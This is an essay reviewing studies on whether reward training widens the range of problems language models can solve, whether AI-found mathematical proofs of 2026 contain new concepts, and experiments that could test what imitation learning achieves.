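A model that solves a problem on 1 per cent of its attempts has a pass@1 of 1 per cent and a pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, of about 92 per cent. So a base model, which has not yet had reward training, can score very low with one attempt and very high with 256.

Reward training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each 1 per cent of the time. After training, the model always solves the first and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 1 to 50 per cent, but its pass@256 has fallen from 92 to 50 per cent. The base model scores higher than the trained model once each is allowed at least 69 attempts per problem.

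*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures: the reward-trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with more. The mathematics tests used Llama 3.1 and several sizes of Qwen2.5, with up to 32 billion weights. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell.

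The runs that compared training methods had no penalty for straying from the base model. The models were therefore free to depart from human-like reasoning, but they mostly repeated reasoning that was already likely under the base model. Adding a small penalty of this kind (a KL penalty) to one method left pass@1 about the same and sharply reduced pass@128.

### Ability or luck

A success on the 200th attempt is hard to interpret. Suppose a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time. It may have a sound 20-step method and get each step right 79 per cent of the time, or it may have no method and be guessing among 100 plausible answers. Either way, its pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, is 92 per cent. Reward training could make the sound method reliable, but it could only teach the guessing model to repeat an answer, which wouldn't help with the next problem.

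Guessing is a concern in competition mathematics. On the AIME, an American competition that many of these studies use, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random 256 times would have about a 23 per cent chance of getting the right answer at least once.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the model's reasoning on problems it rarely solved. Of 25 school-level problems that the base model solved less than 5 per cent of the time, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. On the AIME, the same was true of five of six clear cases. They found the same pattern in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass every test by luck. Most of the successes they saw were therefore probably not blind guesses.

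But even a valid argument can turn up by chance. Yue and colleagues point out that random words would eventually contain a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so the claim that a solution was "already in" the base model is nearly meaningless unless it includes how often the solution appears. Training can easily reinforce a method that appears once in 100 attempts, but a method that appears once in $10^{20}$ attempts is in the model only in a mathematical sense, and training that made it routine would be hard to distinguish from invention.

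Researchers can also easily make the opposite mistake and credit reward training with an ability that the base model already had. A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average will fail all of its first 256 about 77 per cent of the time, so if a reward-trained model solves that problem, the ability will seem new.

### Longer training and the results of 2026

Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would change the result. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that it could. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), Liu's team found that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve, most of all where the starting model is weak.

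*AuXSpec* found that training with rewards clearly expanded the range of problems a model could solve. It trained a 27-billion-weight model to write formal specifications, which state precisely what a program should do. The starting model had already learned from worked examples, but with 256 attempts it still solved fewer problems than the reward-trained model solved with eight. Of about 300 problems, the reward-trained model solved 33 that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved.

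Other work is closer to Yue's result. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models on 120 AIME problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a test of a larger Qwen3 model; the test cost about three dollars. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) averaged the results of five models over three mathematics tests.

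| Study | Model | Attempts | Before reward training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 billion | 256 | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| *What Broke & Why* | Qwen3, 14 billion | 64 | 66.7% | 63.3% |
| Cai and colleagues | Average of five models | 256 | 49.0% | 48.5% |
| *AuXSpec* | 27 billion, specifications | 256 | 85.7% | 96.3% |

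The differences in the first four rows are small. The drop in *What Broke & Why* is the same size as the effect one problem would have on the score in a 30-problem test. The individual changes behind the average from Cai and colleagues are much larger, ranging from a gain of 24.5 points for one model on one test to a loss of 18.2 for another. Reward training on mathematics does not reliably reduce the range of problems a model can solve, but it rarely expands that range by much.

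*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics, to explain why scores rise when a model gets only one attempt. It divided each gain into three parts: finishing more often before running out of space, being right more often when finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries. The third part never exceeded 2.1 percentage points after subtracting the reverse cases, in which the starting model solved problems that the later model got wrong in all eight tries.

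Many of the apparent new abilities disappeared with further testing. Yang examined 144 cases in which only the reward-trained model had solved a physics problem. In most of them, the starting model also succeeded when it got more attempts, or the difference disappeared when the models tried again. The difference remained in only five cases. But Yang's starting models had already learned to write long chains of reasoning, often by imitating a stronger model, so reward training may have had less to add.

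Yang's sample included ProRL v2, a later version of the model from the long-training study. On physics problems, within the length limit used in its training, its entire gain came from finishing its answers more often. It did reliably solve three problems that its starting model had failed every time, and there were no problems where the reverse happened. Across the 20 models, though, the length of training was almost unrelated to how many such problems a model gained. ProRL's result may depend more on its tasks and its weak starting model than on how long it was trained.

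### How training narrows what a model writes

Zhang and colleagues measured the loss of variety by taking 16 responses to each problem and counting how many different openings they had, based on the first 300 characters. The 4-billion-weight base model averaged 15.6 different openings, and the reward-trained model averaged 3.2. Nearly all of the reward-trained model's responses began with some version of "Alright, I have this problem". The number of different final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0. Part of that fall came from the model getting more answers right, since all correct answers to a problem are the same.

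Forcing the base model to begin with the stock opening "Alright" recovered 35 per cent of the improvement in pass@1. Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write most of each answer but used the reward-trained model's next token wherever the two models' first choices differed. They differed at about 4 per cent of tokens, or roughly 250 times in a typical answer, and replacing those tokens recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement. Three-quarters of the replacements they examined were ordinary changes of wording. Inserting words such as "Wait" by a fixed rule made the base model worse.

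The mixture kept more of the base model's variety, with 9.7 different openings. Given 256 attempts, it solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, about 6 points more than either model alone, although its lead over the base model could be chance. So at least some of the reward-trained model's decisions are useful without the narrowing that usually comes with them.

In theory, the narrowing need not happen. Under the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, rewarding correct answers makes them more likely on every problem, so pass@k should rise or stay the same for every $k$. But real training adjusts one set of weights for all problems at once, which *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models as a choice among strategies that many problems share.

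Suppose an established calculation solves 90 problems out of 100, and an unusual formalism solves only the other 10. A model that uses the calculation nine times in ten has a pass@1 of 82 per cent. With 50 attempts at each problem, it solves almost all 100. If reward training makes it always use the calculation, its pass@1 rises to 90 per cent, but it can no longer solve the other 10 problems in any number of attempts. A test that measures only average accuracy would not detect that the model had stopped using the formalism.

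### What helps reward training find something new

The usual training method gives no help with problems that the model never solves. It compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar r$ is the group's average, and $\sigma$ is the spread of rewards within the group (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). If every attempt fails, every $A_i$ is zero and the weights do not change. With eight attempts at a problem the model solves 1 per cent of the time, this happens in 92 per cent of groups.

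Cai and colleagues overcame this with a small amount of teaching. In each of three rounds, they chose about 20 problems that the model could barely solve or could not solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed every attempt, but failed 38 that the base models had solved.

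Yue and colleagues had also found that a model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. In both studies, much of the increase in the range of problems solved came from imitating a teacher that already had the missing methods. A limit set by the teacher's abilities fits these results better than a limit set by imitation itself. That doesn't explain where the first teacher gets its methods, and reinforcement learning had played a large part in R1's training.

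AlphaGo Zero had no teacher, but its training avoided the problem of groups in which every attempt fails. It played against itself, so every game had a winner and a loser to learn from, however badly both sides played. Its search also gave the network a better choice to learn from at every move. Its designers mixed random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25 per cent. Spread over a whole board, the noise adds an average of about 0.0007 to each move's probability, which is seven times the probability that the human-trained network gave to move 37.

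The language models in these studies had much less help. In one of Yue's experiments, a model made eight attempts at each of 2,000 training problems and was told only whether its final answers were correct. Yue and colleagues suggest that weak exploration may explain their results, and that better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might change them. AlphaGo Master is some evidence for this, since it began with human games and became far stronger than the best human players. The language models were also small by the standards of 2026, so their failures are weak evidence about the much stronger systems behind that year's AI proofs.

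## Whether AI proofs of 2026 contain new concepts

In spring 2026, Byrnes remarked that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite their achievements, had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. He had good reason to say this at the time. In Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026), the mathematician Lauren Williams said that AI was not yet good at creative leaps, or at problems very unlike those already solved. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs and keeps the best ones, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 and matched it on 36. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months.

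The proofs that followed were much harder to find, but a hard proof can still consist of familiar ideas. It may extend a known tool, combine known tools in a new way, or introduce a new definition or framework. A new framework comes closest to what Benson-Tilsen means by novelty, although combining known tools can lead to one, as it did in group theory.

### Old tools in new combinations

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement, but the model found a better one using algebraic number theory. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the proof's tools had been standard in that field for decades, but the mathematicians involved thought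 using them on this problem was far-fetched.

Thomas Bloom, who helped to explain the proof, said that to find it, a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, work on the assumption that Erdős was wrong, want to move his construction into more general number systems, and know a fairly specialised theory. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. This fits the defenders' argument that an AI trained on everyone's writing can combine knowledge that one person rarely has. But the model also kept the scale fixed and moved to ever richer number systems, a choice that Will Sawin said was not obvious to any human. The natural approach was to take ever larger pieces of one number system, which only leads back to Erdős's bound.

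A much more famous result came on 6 October, when OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. Alex Kontorovich told Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, that a human who had done this would have won an instant Fields Medal. Yet a proof can evidently deserve that medal without containing a new concept, since mathematicians who studied this one found many familiar ideas. Jonathan Keating said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that people had toyed with much of it, but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put it together.

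The best-documented case is a theorem about quantum computers. Turturean obtained the proof with a non-public Anthropic model and published it in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). Quantum algorithms can be enormously faster than ordinary ones when their input has a special structure, such as a hidden period. The theorem implies that when such structure isn't guaranteed, an ordinary algorithm can answer yes-or-no questions nearly as well on most inputs.

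If a quantum algorithm reads its input $t$ times, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial $p$ in the input bits, with degree $d$ at most $2t$. The theorem says that unless $p$ is nearly constant, some single bit has a substantial influence on it:

$$\max_i \text{Inf}_i(p)\ \ge\ c\,\frac{\text{Var}(p)^{5/2}}{d^{6}}$$

$\text{Var}(p)$ measures how much $p$ varies between inputs, and $c$ is a constant. An ordinary algorithm can read the most influential bit, then the next, until the answer is nearly determined. Earlier bounds for general polynomials involved $2^d$ instead of a power of $d$. At $d=100$, $d^6$ is $10^{12}$ and $2^d$ is about $10^{30}$.

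Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, traced the steps of the proof to earlier work. A certificate is a set of input bits that settles the answer. A fractional certificate gives each bit a weight, so that any input with a different answer differs in bits weighing at least 1 in total. Researchers had studied these since 2013, and Lovett and Zhang had connected them to the conjecture in 2023. Other people had also proved that low-degree polynomials have cheap fractional certificates. What nobody had was a good enough link between cheap certificates and influential bits. The AI proof supplied one. If $K(x)$ is the total weight of the certificate for input $x$, then

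$$\max_i \text{Inf}_i(f)\ \ge\ 4\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1_{f(x)=1}}{K(x)}\right]\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1_{f(x)=0}}{K(x)}\right]$$

for any function $f$ that answers 1 or 0, provided it gives both answers. Suppose the two answers are equally common and every certificate weighs 10. The right-hand side is then $4\times\frac1{20}\times\frac1{20}$, or 1 per cent, so there is some bit that changes the answer for at least 1 per cent of inputs when flipped. As far as Blanc and colleagues knew, even the version for ordinary certificates was new.

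Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) gave a shorter argument in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, which appeared on the same day as that exposition. They took only a special case of this inequality from the AI proof and built the rest on their own earlier framework. The essential new material therefore seems to be one inequality between already defined quantities. It is an important discovery, but a specialist could understand the statement at once, which was not true of Grassmann's book.

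### A new method for waves

In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge formulated in 1991. A wave that starts spread around a sphere can converge on the centre and briefly become much larger there. The conjecture is, roughly, that such focusing is short-lived, so an average over time is much milder than the worst moment.

Analysts measure the size of a wave $f$ by $\|f\|_p=\left(\int|f|^p\right)^{1/p}$, which gives more weight to high peaks as $p$ grows. The critical value of $p$ in $n$ dimensions is $p_c=2n/(n-1)$, which is 3 in three-dimensional space. At this value, a three-dimensional wave of frequency about $R$ can grow by a factor of order $R^{1/3}$ at a single moment, but the proof limits the growth averaged over time to order $(\log R)^{2/3}$. If $R$ rises from a thousand to a million, $R^{1/3}$ rises tenfold and $(\log R)^{2/3}$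 rises by a factor of about 1.6.

*OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture* (Wang, 2026) explains the method to specialists in this branch of analysis. The proof first filters the wave by direction and records the result in what Wang calls a current, a field of matrices that depends on space, time and invented extra variables. It adds the filtered waves together before squaring them, so the current preserves how they reinforce or cancel one another.

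The next step uses quaternions, four-part numbers for which the order of multiplication matters. On each slice of the enlarged space, the proof solves an equation that prescribes a determinant built from an unknown function's second derivatives. Where the current has density $\mu$, the solution has a depth of about $\mu^{1/(n-1)}$. Multiplying depth by density gives

$$\mu^{1/(n-1)}\times\mu=\mu^{n/(n-1)}$$

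and since $\mu$ measures the square of the wave, this is the wave to the power $2n/(n-1)$, exactly the critical exponent. Adding it up over a slice gives an energy. Finally, the proof shows that this energy can't grow much as time passes.

Wolff began an influential line of earlier work that used induction on scales, which derives bounds at one level of detail from bounds at another. Each such step can lose information about how waves cancel. Wang suggests the new approach, which he calls the coherent energy method, may work because it keeps this information in a conserved quantity.

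The method has human precedents. Denis Serre had combined a conserved field of matrices with a determinant equation to prove a different inequality, and Gerald Kaiser had constructed a conserved current for another kind of wave by shifting it through imaginary distances. But Serre's argument defines the function and the conserved field on the same space, while OpenAI's proof defines the function only on slices. The calculation in OpenAI's proof therefore yields an inequality for how the energy changes, with an extra term that a correction must cancel.

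Of the proofs that people have explained in detail, this is the best candidate for a new framework. It can count as new even though it has precursors, because matrices had them too. Cayley made tables of coefficients into single objects, and OpenAI's model did the same with the combined effect of many waves. The resulting object has its own conservation law. Whether it is as useful as a matrix depends on what else people or models can do with it.

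### Proofs that people have barely begun to read

A two-by-two array with rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$ has the determinant $ad-bc$. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives its permanent, $ad+bc$. For a 13-by-13 array, each has more than six billion terms. Gaussian elimination, which is related to the Han dynasty author's method of subtracting columns, finds the determinant with fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that no combination of additions and multiplications gives a comparable shortcut for the permanent. Computer scientists call this result VP ≠ VNP and had sought a proof since 1979.

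It is hard to say what ideas these proofs contain. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes Anthropic's 70-page paper, which lists an internal Claude model as its author, and quotes Anthropic's note that no human mathematician had checked it. The proof had already passed a check in Lean, a language whose checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, the two companies' proofs differ in approach. Tom Gur of Cambridge called the progress unprecedented. Varun Kanade of Oxford thought the results might bring a solution to the more famous P versus NP problem closer, but that it would probably need new approaches. Both were commenting on the theorem's importance, and it was too early for them to judge its ideas.

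Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) claims more specifically that many of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are like matrices but can have more than two dimensions. Root.cz concludes that AI is creating new general-purpose mathematical tools. Solving several old problems with one framework is good evidence that the framework is a useful concept. But mathematicians had long studied the geometry of tensors, and Root.cz does not identify any definition that the field lacked. The models may have extended a human framework or built a new one inside it.

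The Riemann hypothesis is even harder to judge. It concerns the zeta function, which Bernhard Riemann studied in 1859, and if true, it limits how far the number of primes up to a given point can differ from a smooth estimate. AI had already made progress on the function in August 2026. That month, James Maynard of Oxford said in Scientific American's *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* that the problem had needed a "new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. This already made Byrnes's remark seem out of date.

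On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 16 years to read at one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day. Claude's description in ordinary language was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. Keating's first impression was that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of it was theory-building and how much was existing technique.

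In March, Terence Tao had said mathematicians were fairly sure that the hypothesis would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* cites this remark, but describes the proof as too long, broad and rough to tell whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. The proof might also show that existing tools were enough, contrary to Tao's expectation.

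It is also unclear which ideas came from the AI. Steven Strogatz said that Alpöge had evidently played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* The same report says that Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician, had worked on the problem for almost 12 years without AI and released an incomplete draft on the same day. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, said the draft took a completely different approach and was credible, without major gaps.

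### The search for curves of high rank

In work on elliptic curves, by contrast, AI broke records, but the central idea came from humans. An elliptic curve has an equation of the form $y^2=x^3+ax+b$. Mathematicians look for points on the curve whose coordinates are both fractions, and they can generate new points from old ones. A curve's rank is the number of independent points needed to generate all the rest, apart from a finite number of exceptions. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

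Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024. In August 2026, Alpöge and Ava Howell used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reproduces the prompt, which is fairly simple. It contained a definition of rank, a request for a curve with 30 independent points, and instructions for submitting an answer.

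People and AI have since searched about $10^{19}$ curves and found three of rank at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. *Rank ≥ 32* (Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li, 2026) lists 32 points on one of these curves, which has a 71-digit coefficient. A search this large is possible because a computer can test each candidate with very little computation, which is not true of attempts at a long proof.

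All the new curves came from a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, slicing a particular kind of surface in the right way. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, extended this known technique by finding several more surfaces that work. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, said that settling whether ranks have a limit seems to need a new idea. His collaborator Lewis Combes had half expected someone to advertise an unpublished method by setting a new record every week, but he saw no hint that any person or computer had such a method.

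So a strong model, a clear score and an easy way to check answers do not guarantee a new concept. But the contest does not show that the models were incapable of forming one. The score rewarded finding a single better curve, and Elkies's method was still producing better curves, so winning did not require a new theory.

### How the systems were trained and run

AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind system, is better documented than the systems behind the autumn results. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) explains that DeepMind translated about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean and trained the system by reinforcement learning, much as it had trained AlphaZero. When AlphaProof is given a hard problem, it also creates millions of similar ones, attempts them and learns from the results. It therefore keeps learning while it works on the problem, which Byrnes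 says a frozen imitator cannot do.

Public accounts of the later systems mostly describe how people ran them. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort used about 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars.

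Turturean's disclosure describes the division of labour in more detail. Turturean chose the problem and built the research system at the company Physical Superintelligence. Copies of the Anthropic model then searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, combined and tested them, and supervised one another. This resembles amplification, but it used copies of an AI whose training is not public instead of faithful copies of a person.

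Neither account describes how developers trained the underlying model or how much of its ability came from reward training. Reward training had become so common that it very probably played a large part. A success by such a system cannot show what imitation alone would have achieved.

Lean can supply the reward in training, as it did for AlphaProof, show which attempts have failed while a system works on a proof, or confirm a finished argument. For local smoothing, 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and the Lean version a day later. That order suggests that the model found the main argument without Lean checking each step, although Lean may have had a large role in its training.

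### Solving and understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. The Riemann proof two months later was an extreme example of a problem solved without understanding. Kevin Buzzard, who helped verify it, said that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but did not know what the proof was.

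The distinction matters here because Lean tests only for correctness. Venkatesh, in *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines*, recalls a question that the mathematician Edward Huntington raised about definitions. In an algebra of logic, one can define "$a$ or $b$" as "not (not-$a$ and not-$b$)". The axioms give no reason to single out this definition from the countless useless ones they also permit, and Lean will accept them all. A system rewarded only for complete proofs has a reason to form concepts that make proofs easier for it to find, but not concepts that would merely help people understand.

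Venkatesh thinks that human concepts suit the limits of human memory and attention, so others might suit a machine better. His example is a problem AlphaProof solved: find all positive whole numbers $a$ and $b$ for which the greatest common divisor of $a^n+b$ and $b^n+a$ is the same for every large enough $n$. Venkatesh usually looks at remainders after division by a prime, because school algebra mostly still works with them. After some calculation, this led him to the primes that divide $ab+1$. AlphaProof directly used remainders after division by $ab+1$ itself.

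The rest of the argument is short. Since $ab$ leaves the same remainder as $-1$ when divided by $ab+1$, one can show that $ab+1$ divides both $a^n+b$ and $b^n+a$ for infinitely many $n$. For example, if $a=2$ and $b=3$, then $ab+1$ is 7, and $n=5$ gives 35 and 245, both multiples of 7. For infinitely many other $n$, $a^n$ and $b^n$ both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by $ab+1$, so the two numbers leave the same remainders as $1+b$ and $1+a$. If the common divisor never changes, $ab+1$ must therefore also divide $1+b$ and $1+a$, which is possible only when $a=b=1$.

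A number theorist can easily translate between the two approaches, so this is not a concept beyond human understanding. Venkatesh also acknowledges that AlphaProof may just have tried many divisors. But the example suggests that a machine with a much larger working memory may need fewer concepts, because it can write out what a person has to abbreviate. That might be one reason the Riemann proof is so long. Length alone is poor evidence for this, though, since Claude's Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had proved in the 1990s, also ran to 13 million lines.

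It can take a long time to recognise a new concept, even in human work. Patel points out in his introduction to *Terence Tao*, a March interview, that Copernicus's model of the planets at first made worse predictions than Ptolemy's. Lean could not have helped people recognise the value of that model, or helped Grassmann's readers see that his undefined elements were worth the effort. Judgements made in late 2026 may therefore miss a concept that later proves important, or overrate a method that turns out to solve only one problem.

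### What this means for models that began as imitators

Language models are first trained to imitate humans, but this has evidently not kept them from finding ideas that specialists consider new. By December, mathematicians no longer agreed that models had nothing conceptual to offer. Maynard saw a real idea in the August result, and Wang described a method that was new to his field.

The local smoothing proof is also some evidence against Byrnes's claim that models can work well only with concepts from their training text. The proof's equation makes sense only given its current, and its energy makes sense only given the equation, so whatever produced the proof had to build each concept on the one before. Byrnes could reply that this chain is short compared with all of linear algebra, that its materials were already in the literature, and that OpenAI may have updated the model's weights during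 the work. Public accounts do not establish whether OpenAI did so.

None of these results isolates the effect of imitation from the effects of reward, the number of attempts, or the people who chose the problems and sometimes the ideas. Masullo's draft bears more directly on what imitation could do, because if he completes it successfully, a faithful copy of him with the same 12 years of learning could in principle have proved the Riemann hypothesis too.

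## Experiments that would separate the views

To find out what imitation can do by itself, researchers would have to test it without reward, repeated attempts or human direction, on questions where the views imply different results.

The views differ on whether an imitator can reproduce months of learning, whether many short human steps can together produce a new concept, and whether there are useful concepts that humans cannot reach at all.

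### A test for each dispute

To test whether an imitator can go on learning, engineers could record many programs learning a game and cut off each record when the learner has reached perhaps half its eventual score. They would train an imitator on these records, freeze its weights and let it keep playing to see whether it beats the best score in the records. Letting the original learners continue would show how much improvement was possible.

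To test whether work done in short steps can produce new concepts, researchers could assign 100 hours of work on an unfamiliar branch of mathematics to one person, to ten people working in turn for ten hours each, or to 100 people working in turn for an hour each. Workers could pass on only written notes. The last worker would try to solve problems that require a definition missing from the study material. Running twenty teams of each kind would take 6,000 hours of work in total. The test could be repeated cheaply with language models that lose their context at each handover. In Ought's relays, the closest existing experiment, each programmer had only a few minutes.

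It is harder to test whether a concept is beyond human reach, because people may not have found it yet. A newly invented board game would help, since nobody would start with centuries of theory. Ten separate groups could study the game for a year while a program learned it by self-play. Researchers would then extract concepts from the program, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. They would check which concepts any group had found, which ones players could learn from examples, and which ones also appeared in a model trained to imitate the players.

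The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of what the groups missed. If they report $N$ findings, counting repeats, and $N_1$ of those were each reported by only one group, the estimated chance that the next finding will be new is $N_1/N$. If 20 of 200 findings were each reported by only one group, that chance is 10 per cent. If the estimate fell almost to zero and the program still had many useful ideas that no group had found, people would probably reach those ideas very rarely, at least within a year.

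*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) applies the same estimate to language models. It argues that discoveries, which are by definition missing from the training text, must come from the probability left over for unseen facts, and that this probability depends on how many facts the text contains exactly once. Engineers could test this by training models on texts that differ only in how often they repeat their facts.

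Byrnes has explicitly stated his prediction for the frozen imitator. Most of the other entries below are inferences from what people said about related questions, and those people might not agree with them.

| View | Frozen imitator, records cut off early | 100 one-hour workers against one person | Imitator of a new game's players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Stays near the best recorded score | Relay falls far short | Recombines the players' ideas |
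| Wyeth and Cohen | Today's may stall; a faithful one keeps improving | No clear prediction | Finds what the players would have found, but sooner |
| Christiano | No clear prediction, since amplification retrains the model each round | Relay is inefficient but gets there with enough workers | Many copies together pass any single player |
| Yudkowsky and Wei Dai | No clear prediction | Relay stalls where an idea needs long acquaintance | No clear prediction |
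| Critics who stress rare moves | Improves only through moves the teachers sometimes made | Both stall where early steps look pointless | Misses useful ideas that self-play finds |

### Imitators that seem to learn

In 2022, Laskin and colleagues introduced algorithm distillation, which trains a transformer to imitate the process of learning, using records of reinforcement learners improving at their tasks. With its weights frozen, the transformer then appears to improve at new tasks in the same way. Critics objected that the new tasks were simple and very similar to the old ones, so the transformer may only have had to identify which variant it was facing.

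*Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* tried to rule this out by scrambling the images and action buttons in many random ways, so that no fixed solution would work. One of its graphs shows the teacher barely beating random play over 31 episodes while the frozen student climbs much higher. A commenter on Byrnes's March 2026 post took this as a student outgrowing its teacher. Byrnes replied that nobody can learn to improve from a teacher that isn't improving, so the student had probably trained on later episodes that aren't in the graph. The commenter came to agree, because the student had trained on shortened records that kept about one episode in eight, so its teacher must have run about eight times as long. Byrnes compared the student to someone who watches a friend spend an hour finding a video-game boss's weak point and then beats the boss in five minutes. That person has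 learned how to beat the boss, which is different from learning how to learn.

The same participant thought OmniRL was better evidence. It was trained on a great many randomly generated small worlds and then, with its weights frozen, improved at standard tasks unlike any of them. It did not beat competent learners trained on each task separately, and it works only with a limited list of situations and actions. Still, it suggests that a frozen network can hold a fairly general way of learning about small worlds.

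Another participant wrote a quick program that passes a miniature version of the cutoff test. The teacher was a standard rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. At step $t$ it picks the machine $a$ with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the machine's average payout so far and $n_a$ is the number of times the rule has tried it. A recurrent network trained on 50-step records of this rule went on learning successfully up to step 100. But the teacher's entire knowledge is two numbers per machine. A deep Q network stores what it knows in hundreds of thousands of weights, and Byrnes's doubts are about learning on that scale or larger.

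Byrnes had seen no paper in which a student invented strategies that its teacher never used, and he argued that anyone who had seen this happen would have built the whole paper around it. That is a fair point, but it is an argument from silence, and the experiment takes few enough resources that nobody should have to rely on that argument. The fairest version would use complete records from many games and cut off the record only in the test game. If every record stopped at the halfway mark, the imitator would have no example of a learner getting past it and would be unlikely to do so itself.

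### Language models that stop in the past

Another test is whether a model trained to imitate humans can make a discovery that people have already made but that it has never read about. Telling a modern model to pretend it lives in the past does not remove its later knowledge. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), up to a fifth of the answers contained giveaways such as a disclaimer of knowledge "as of 1914". Fine-tuning on period prose gave more convincing results, but readers could still tell them from real period writing. The reliable method is to train a model from scratch on old text.

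The largest such model described by spring 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, compared it with a twin trained on the modern web. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Poor machine transcription probably explains some of the remaining gap. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions.

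In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM and tested several historical models for leaks of later knowledge. They questioned the models on 1,744 events from before and after each model's cutoff, and counted an answer if it added correct information, even if it gave the wrong year. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made GPT-1900, which is in the last row.

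| Model | Weights | Training text | Cutoff | Earlier events known | Later events known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
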